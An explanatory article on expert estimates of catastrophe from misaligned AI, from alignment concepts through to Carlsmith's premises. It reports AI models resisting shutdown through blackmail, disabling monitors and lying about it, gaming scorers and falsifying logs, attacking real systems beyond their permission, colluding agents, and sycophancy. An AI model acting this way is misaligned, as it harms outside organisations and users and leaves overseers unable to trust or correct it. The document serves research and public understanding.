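# Expert estimates of catastrophic risk from misaligned AI since generative AI

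## What an alignment failure is and what the estimates measure

Generative AI models learn from very large amounts of data to produce text, images, computer code or actions on a computer. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend. Since OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies have estimated the probability that misaligned systems will cause a catastrophe. Their estimates range from almost zero to almost certain, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they are answering different questions.

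### How a model learns something its makers did not intend

Developers train a generative model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this work into two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and the procedure corrects the weights wherever the network's output is wrong. For a text model, the task is mostly to predict the next fragment of text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has learned a great deal about the world but has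 no particular tendency to be helpful or honest.

Post-training is meant to supply that tendency. Developers train the base model further on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people who rate answers, or from a second model trained to predict those ratings. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from a program that checks whether the answer is correct or the code runs.

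Developers want true and useful answers, but these scores measure only whether a rater approved or a test passed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an early case in which people judged, through a camera, whether a robotic claw had grasped a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it looked as if it were grasping, and the judges gave it high marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The training procedure had not malfunctioned, since all it does is raise the score. Closer scrutiny will catch a badly placed claw, but raters can penalise only the misbehaviour they notice, so training may favour subtler versions of it, as Ngo and colleagues point out. This becomes harder to avoid as the outputs become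 long documents or large programs that no rater can check in full.

Even a perfect training score would not show that a model is aligned, because training checks behaviour and cannot check motives. A network whose answers track the truth and one whose answers track what the raters believe get identical scores as long as the raters are right, so training does not favour either. The difference shows only when the raters are wrong. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy experiment in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the experimenters supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it could not use. In what is called goal misgeneralisation, it had learned to collect keys, which had worked as well in training as learning to open boxes.

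A system has a "goal" or "motive" here, in the sense these researchers use, if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A program can do this without experiencing any wants, so the argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

### Misuse, error and misalignment

An alignment failure is harmful or unwanted behaviour that comes from what the system was trained to pursue, rather than from a user's bad intent or a lack of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes nearly the same distinctions and gives an example of each. A hacker who uses an AI system to attack a country's infrastructure is misusing it, because the system does what its user asks against the developer's wishes. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line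 because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The resulting blackout would be a mistake. A misaligned system might give confident answers that withstand its human overseers' scrutiny, despite having the knowledge that they are false.

That last example depends on what counts as "knowledge", and Shah and colleagues concede that they use the word very broadly, so that even an ingrained bias from training counts. A more practical test is to ask what would happen if the system became more capable. Better information about the transmission line would have prevented the blackout, but a more capable key-collecting agent would only have collected keys faster. Greater ability does not correct a wrong goal, and may well make things worse, because the system then pursues that goal more competently.

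These categories can overlap. A misaligned system might enlist a criminal to help copy its own weights to an outside computer, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues also distinguish a fourth category, structural risks, where harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems and no single one of them is at fault.

These distinctions matter because most survey questions cover harm that AI causes by any route. In May and June 2026, respondents to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, were asked for the chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that they most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so much of what they were forecasting is misuse and error. A person's figure for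 "catastrophe from AI" can be read as an upper limit on their figure for catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the gap between the two is usually unknown.

### Instrumental convergence and loss of control

The worry that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than just a nuisance, depends on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give a capable system the same reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. A system that trades shares, one that searches for mathematical proofs and one that manages a warehouse would each fail at its task if someone switched it off. Each could do more with extra computing power or money, and each would score worse by its present goal if an engineer replaced that goal with another. A system that plans well enough to take account of these facts has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, even if nobody built hostility into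 it. Ngo and colleagues add that training on human feedback would give such a system a reason to hide these tendencies during testing.

The thesis concerns what would be useful to a system given its goal, but it doesn't establish that real systems will act accordingly. A program that answers one question and stops gains little from owning a data centre. A system with a modest goal may have an easy, legal way to achieve it, and developers can train against the other ways.

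Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a reason to think the pull is weak at present. His essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that the failures of current models are "bounded". A model may follow the letter of its instructions without doing what the user wanted, or pursue the task so hard that it violates constraints any user would have taken for granted, but it generally does not pretend to do the task while covertly pursuing something unrelated. If that is right, developers can use models to monitor one another without much fear that the monitors will collude.

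The argument seems sound against the worry that an AI has a secret agenda. It is less reassuring about instrumental convergence, because even without a secret agenda, an AI that is too eager to finish its assigned task has a reason to work around an off switch. Barak accepts that bounded failures could do extreme harm in high-stakes settings, and that covert scheming may still emerge in more capable models.

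People who worry about instrumental convergence mostly have in mind loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for it. The systems must have the necessary abilities, such as concealing their behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and withstanding countermeasures. They must have a propensity to use those abilities against human control. And people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity to do so, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to move money. Misalignment is the usual explanation for the propensity, though a person could also deliberately instruct a system to undermine control.

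Writers disagree about how bad an event must be to count as "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that some imply control is lost permanently, while others, including the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, allow for recovery. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity and by how hard they are to halt. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. Two experts with the same view of the future could therefore give estimates of 90% and 1% for "loss of control" because they define it differently.

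### From fifty deaths to extinction

The outcomes in the surveys differ just as widely. LEAP asked about the least severe one, an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A cyberattack that caused that much damage would qualify even if nobody died.

The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the threshold for a harm event. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive.

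Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without mass death. Extinction is the death of everyone or nearly everyone; in one forecasting tournament, it meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. "Existential catastrophe" means extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes most of what people mean by disempowerment.

The outcomes defined by death counts are nested, so any event that meets a higher threshold also meets the lower ones. Disempowerment is outside this ordering because it could happen without any deaths, while a catastrophe that killed a fifth of humanity might leave the survivors free to rebuild. A person can therefore consistently give existential catastrophe, which includes disempowerment, a higher probability than global catastrophe.

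An invented case shows how much one person's estimates for different outcomes can differ. Suppose that in 2032 a power company lets an AI agent run a regional grid. The developers trained the agent on a score that drops with every alarm, and it has learned to stop alarms from registering. During a cold spell the hidden faults accumulate, the grid fails for a week, and 400 people die. Engineers restore the power by hand, and the government bans such agents from the grid. This is an alignment failure and a harm event, but a global catastrophe would involve two million times as many deaths. Someone who expects a future like this might give 70% for a harm event and well under 1% for a global catastrophe.

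Some LEAP forecasters reasoned along these lines, expecting warning events to bring in protective rules before deaths came close to 10% of humanity. The panel's figures are consistent with this reasoning. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 62% for a harm event by 2050. The median forecast for a global AI catastrophe by the same date was 1% if AI advances slowly and 5% if it advances rapidly.

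But a warning can also make matters worse. Barak sketches a future in which a serious but limited AI-assisted terrorist attack panics the American government into restricting new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side is tempted to strike while it has a temporary lead. A reader persuaded by this scenario would see the grid failure as a reason to raise the estimate for catastrophe. A third reader may notice that, after ten more years, there may be nobody left at any company who can restore the grid by hand. If the same happens in banks, armies and ministries, people could lose control of the systems they depend on without anyone else dying, so this reader's high estimate is for disempowerment.

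### What the percentages mean

The probability an expert gives for a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a degree of belief, because the event has no precedent. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can count civilisations that have built superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people across most cognitive work. An expert who says 5% is reporting that they are about as confident of the catastrophe as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn with five red balls and 95 white ones.

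A person's estimate of catastrophic risk is not arbitrary, because it has to be consistent with their other estimates. They can't consistently rate extinction as more likely than existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, or a catastrophe by 2050 as more likely than one by 2100. People who give many probabilities can also be judged on their record. If events they give a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, their 5% estimates deserve some trust. Superforecasters have a proven record of this sort on questions that resolve within months or a few years. We can't tell from this record whether their skill carries over to questions about 2100, and no single outcome would prove a 5% forecast wrong.

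Such a number is informally called P(doom), where P stands for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to use the term, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a rationalist community forum about reasoning and the future of AI. For years it was used mainly by people who already knew the arguments. It spread in 2023, when GPT-4 was new and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to warn about the technology they had helped to create. The term has no agreed definition. "Doom" may mean only extinction or may include disempowerment, and speakers often leave out the time limit. Critics have suggested that quoting a P(doom) serves mainly to show that one belongs among the people who take the subject seriously.

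Speakers also leave out conditions. An unconditional forecast is a person's probability with everything taken into account, including the chance that the technology stalls. A conditional forecast assumes that something else happens first. LEAP asked for forecasts under two scenarios for 2030: in the slow one AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. For a global AI catastrophe by 2100, the median expert gave 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. To get an unconditional figure, one weights each number by the probability of its scenario. If, for simplicity, these two were the only possible futures,

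P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%.

Two people might both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. If the first thinks rapid progress is 25% likely, their overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. If the second thinks it is 75% likely, theirs is 8%. The second estimate is double the first only because the two disagree about how fast AI will progress.

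An estimate may also be conditional on what people do. A researcher could believe that catastrophe is more likely than not if nobody makes any further effort to prevent it, but give an unconditional estimate of 10% because they expect a large and mostly successful effort. If the higher estimate is quoted without its condition, it sounds like the researcher's overall prediction.

A group's estimate also depends on how its members' answers are combined. Suppose ten people give their probability of an existential catastrophe. Nine say 1% and the tenth says 91%. The median is the middle answer when all are in order, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of answers is even. Here the fifth and sixth answers are both 1%, so the median is 1%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, (9 × 1% + 91%) / 10 = 10%. A newspaper could report either figure as the group's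 view without making an arithmetic error.

Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 91%. The median is 1%, which describes the typical respondent but doesn't reflect how worried the tenth expert is, since it would be the same if that expert had said 2% or 99%. The mean is 10%, which does reflect the worry, but nobody in the group gave that estimate, and one answer supplies nine tenths of it. If the tenth expert had meant to type 9.1%, the mean would fall to 1.8%. Which is the better guide depends on why the tenth expert disagrees. The mean is the natural number to act on for someone who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right, and the median is the natural choice for someone who suspects the tenth misread the question. Expert answers about AI risk tend to be lopsided in this way, with many low numbers and a tail of very high ones, so a survey's mean usually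 lies well above its median.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The question reached the general public on 30 May 2023, eleven weeks after the release of GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had proposed the one-sentence format. The first signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, among them Hinton and Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, replied publicly that the government was looking at the matter very carefully.

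Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, objected that speculation about the future drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru pointed out that some of the people raising the alarm had put billions of dollars into the companies building the technology. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that societies can manage several risks at once and listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent ones.

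The sentence the signatories endorsed gives no probability or date, and it does not distinguish misaligned AI from AI used by terrorists. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 90%. By July, reporters were asking researchers for their P(doom).

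## Alignment failures already seen in generative AI

When reporters began asking for these numbers in 2023, the best-known misbehaviour of a generative model was that of the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and it had done little harm. Microsoft had opened the chatbot to a limited group of users a few months earlier, in February, to answer questions and help people search the web. It ran on an early version of GPT-4. In long conversations, its replies sometimes turned hostile or amorous. It told Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Another user reported a message beginning "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as an example of output that nobody intended.

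Microsoft concluded that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that it tended to match users' tone. The company limited each conversation to five questions, and later relaxed the limit. The chatbot could not have carried out its threats, because it could only search the web and write text.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A less dramatic fault reached far more people two years later. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company wanted the model to make better use of users' feedback, its memory of earlier conversations and recent information. The updated model was sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them whatever they said. It endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively.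 *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, to which the model responded with slogans in praise of hunger. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the reward. The developers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes press thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, and OpenAI thinks the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The robotic claw failed in the same way, but this was a commercial product rated by millions of people instead of a few.

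The checks before release failed for a related reason. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but a trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to detect that it has learned to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision. Although its written principles discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. It has since added one and has committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good.

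It is much harder to say who was harmed. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that months of conversations with ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the April update, so the case concerns the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI withdrew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable, along with an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 750,000 people out of 500 million users. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot made any of them worse, since lonely people may use it more, and the report calls the evidence on mental health limited. It also covers some research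 on chatbots as therapy that found better results.

### Bad training that spreads

OpenAI had rewarded something close to flattery, but in February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues described misbehavior in *Emergent Misalignment* that was further from what the model had been trained to do. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person might try. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It recommended dangerous activities, expressed admiration for Nazis and wrote that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected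 questions.

A control experiment suggests why. The researchers trained another copy on the same faulty code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy stayed well behaved. Since the code was the same, the difference must lie in what the examples implied about the assistant. A model that learns to give flawed code to unsuspecting users seems to learn, more generally, to respond as a malicious character would.

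Nobody was harmed, and the experimenters had chosen the bad data on purpose. The damage was also obvious, and researchers at OpenAI later undid most of it in a similar model with a few hundred good examples. The result still matters because developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment closer to real training. They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tests where the cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage code written to detect cheating, although the training had never rewarded sabotage.

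Other researchers have tested models in simulated jobs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and newer ones in which models covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. In another study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about having done so. These tests are weaker evidence than they first appear because the scenarios are contrived and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test might misbehave because the scenario resembles fiction that calls for a villain, or it might behave well because it is being watched, in which case the tests would understate the problem.

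### Agents that entered real systems

Until the summer of 2026, most of the evidence came from simulations. AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, partly to learn what a criminal could do with them. They switch off some of the usual safeguards for these tests, and the targets are supposed to be dummies. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such tests. It found a fourth incident in August.

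An outside partner supplied the tests. In each, the model had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious package in the public library from which programmers install most software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

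Anthropic first described these incidents as close to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that account and called the behaviour misaligned. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 episode from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuit of its task. In most reruns of the research model's episode, that model carried on with the attack.

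Anthropic could not find a single cause of the misbehaviour in the training. In each incident, one model worked alone on the exercise it had been given, and the company found no attempt by the model to hide what it had done.

On 8 July, OpenAI started a set of hacking tests that launched tens of thousands of its AI agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets could not be attacked in the permitted way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and ran their own code on its servers.

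OpenAI let in two investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could be marked as passing tasks they could not do. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and one of them issued hundreds of assignments to the others. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside the rules, but they took part because they expected it to help their "peers". At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

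Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false entries. As far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials. In the cases they saw, the stated purpose was to fool the scorer rather than a person. This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who reads a falsified record will still be misled.

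The investigation has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their text, though they report that it removed nothing important beyond what they marked. There was too much material for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. They saw no sign that it lied, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had already called, after the breach, for independent inquiries that would cover both questions.

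OpenAI's disclosures made the affair look less like a single accident. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, the end of the period investigators could examine. The company paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and its chief scientist was among several insiders who warned publicly that safety work was not keeping up.

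### A growing problem or ordinary defects

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, reviewed the Hugging Face breach in September. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's default interpretation is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more worried that the way developers now train agents may give them aims nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, pointed out that all three conditions for loss of control (ability, propensity and opportunity) had come together in a real system.

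There is a good case for treating these failures as ordinary defects, which engineers find and fix in every new technology. So far they have done the same here. Microsoft shortened the conversations, and OpenAI withdrew the flattering model within days. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its newer models also do better. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. The newer models should have done worse if misalignment simply grew with capability.

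The 30% is hard to interpret because Anthropic reports that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this experiment. The company is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. A configuration error also does not explain every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

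People who think the predicted problem is growing can point to the progression from a chatbot that wrote in 2023 that it could hack someone to agents that hacked several organisations in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake. The Hugging Face agents also did some of what instrumental convergence predicts, since they gathered access and tampered with evidence as a means to a different end.

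But part of this trend comes from greater capability and access. The agents of 2026 were better at hacking than Bing's chatbot, and companies had given them tools and days to work, so they could do more damage even if their motives were no worse. They also showed little of the self-preservation that the theory predicts. Some agents joined experiments that put their own task at risk, and in several cases crashed or ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. This fits Boaz Barak's description of current failures as bounded quite well, because the agents were trying to get a passing score on their assigned task. But hundreds of agents colluded to get that score, which fits less well with his hope that models can therefore monitor one another without colluding.

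Total misbehavior can rise even when each new model is better behaved than the last. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 8 of every 10,000 runs and its successor in only 3, but companies run the successor twenty times as often. The number of misbehaving runs then rises by a factor of 7.5, and each may do more damage because the successor is more capable. An engineer who measures faults per run will therefore report progress while a security officer sees more intrusions.

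The view that these are ordinary defects seems right about the individual faults but too confident about how people find them, which must happen before a developer can fix them. Users discovered the flattery after the company's tests had missed it. Anthropic identified its fourth incident, from January 2026, only in August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's statement that the surroundings were simulated as true. Other safeguards would have caught it, including those that block actions as they happen. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's breakouts,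 but that the ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind what the models can do.

### What assessors conclude about present systems

None of these incidents came near a global catastrophe, and official and company assessments mostly rated the present risk of one as low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, because agents lose track of long tasks, cannot reliably copy themselves to new computers and keep running, and would have to combine many such abilities in the real world. It also reported that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

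The report drew on evidence published before December 2025, and its first reason has since weakened. In July some agents worked for days and divided a complicated project among hundreds of other agents. The report's reason about persistence has held up better. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, largely because many of the agents' runs had ended and because they had learned little about the scorer from the attack. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that any agent kept itself running past its allotted time.

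Companies have begun to publish assessments of their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) asked whether misaligned actions by models in use in the summer of 2025 might contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly sabotage research meant to make later models safe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4, the model they mainly studied, had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. METR and an internal team reviewed the report, and both agreed with the risk level but doubted parts of the argument and evidence.

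METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the report's supporting claims weak without further analysis. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable to consider, but it now looks like weaker evidence because the January intrusion that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of the same model. The intrusion happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not refute METR's observation, but it does show that an incident can go undetected for months.

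In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability.

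The August argument depends largely on the premise that the models cannot do much in secret. Anthropic has seen no covert sabotage, which is good evidence that there has been little of it if the premise holds, but much weaker evidence if it doesn't. The premise is somewhat harder to rely on because the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, though a model whose reasoning misleads a monitor is still some way from being able to plan and hide a long campaign.

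METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the agents that AI companies use internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. This assessment held up fairly well when the July breach happened later, and it is one of the few in this field that events have tested so soon. A minimal rogue deployment is still very far from a catastrophe, so this conclusion does not contradict Anthropic's.

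These ratings cannot be compared with the percentages in the surveys. "Low" and "very low" have no agreed numerical value, and the company that assigns them has an interest in the result. The ratings also apply to particular models with their present abilities and safeguards, while someone who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is mostly thinking about systems that nobody has built. The UN panel also distinguishes the risk from current models from the risk from future systems. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

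Low risk now is therefore compatible with high risk later. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two people agree that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is 0.1% in 2026. One expects developers to keep pace with the problem and the chance to stay at 0.1% each year, which adds up to about 0.8% over the eight years to the end of 2033. The other expects the chance to double every year as the systems become more capable, reaching 12.8% in 2033 and totaling about 23% over the same period. Both could read every incident report from 2026 and agree about today's models, because they disagree only about whether the yearly risk will grow.

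## Joseph Carlsmith's estimate from six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated about a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying his probabilities for six steps leading to it. Joseph Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that funds research on AI safety, and he finished the report a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. Giving each step its own probability lets people who agree about today's models but disagree about 2033 find which steps they disagree on, and by how much. More than thirty people have since given their own probabilities for the same steps, so their estimates can be compared in this way.

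The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model lets them work out, about as well as a person could, what they would gain from more computing power or what would happen if they tried to stop people from switching them off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, does not qualify because its model covers only the board. Several simpler programs working together could qualify.

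Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should live to see whether he was right. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Capable planning agents become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
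| Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

### Building and deploying the agents

Carlsmith spends little time on feasibility. His 65% estimate draws on other people's forecasts, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that starts from the human brain, extrapolates the growth of machine learning and gives more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. He argues that being unable to forecast technology fifty years ahead is no reason to assume a low probability, and that giving less than 10% would be strangely confident.

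He expects strong incentives mainly because so much of what people want done, such as running a company or a series of experiments, seems to require planning. Training methods may also produce planning agents whether or not anyone asks for them, and he counts that as an incentive too. Similarly, if flammable wood is the cheapest material for tables, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants a table that burns easily.

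The best objection to this premise is that collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. One program could propose business plans, another could predict their earnings, and a third could check whether a panel of judges would find them legal. Carlsmith concedes that people have a poor record of predicting which tasks need which mental abilities, and this accounts for most of his 20% doubt. But he points out that the three programs together may amount to a planning agent. A company could keep people involved as a check, but they would slow it down, and its competitors might not do the same.

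The premise about alignment is harder to assess. It covers only power-seeking, so a grid controller that neglects one town during storms does not count, however harmful it is, unless it also does something like resist removal from the grid. An agent that would seize power in some physically possible situation is still safe in practice if it never meets that situation. Carlsmith thinks it will be very difficult to build agents that are safe in every possible situation, but he is much less sure that it will be difficult to make them safe in the situations they actually meet, so he gives the premise only 40%.

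This step relies on instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of that thesis establishes a version strong enough for the argument. An agent that seeks some power need not seek enough to disempower humanity, and training might well produce agents that never consider seeking it, since developers penalise any power-seeking they notice. Carlsmith anticipated this second possibility and replied that such an agent would have to understand that power would serve its goal yet consistently ignore this, which he thinks would be delicate to train.

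He also addresses the observation that most people are not especially power-hungry. He argues that few people try to found a billion-dollar company because the effort is rarely worthwhile, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a good reply to the view that intelligent planners are indifferent to power, but it is weaker evidence that they would take power from others, because many people who would cross the street for the cheque would not steal it. Carlsmith says this part of the argument is one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead.

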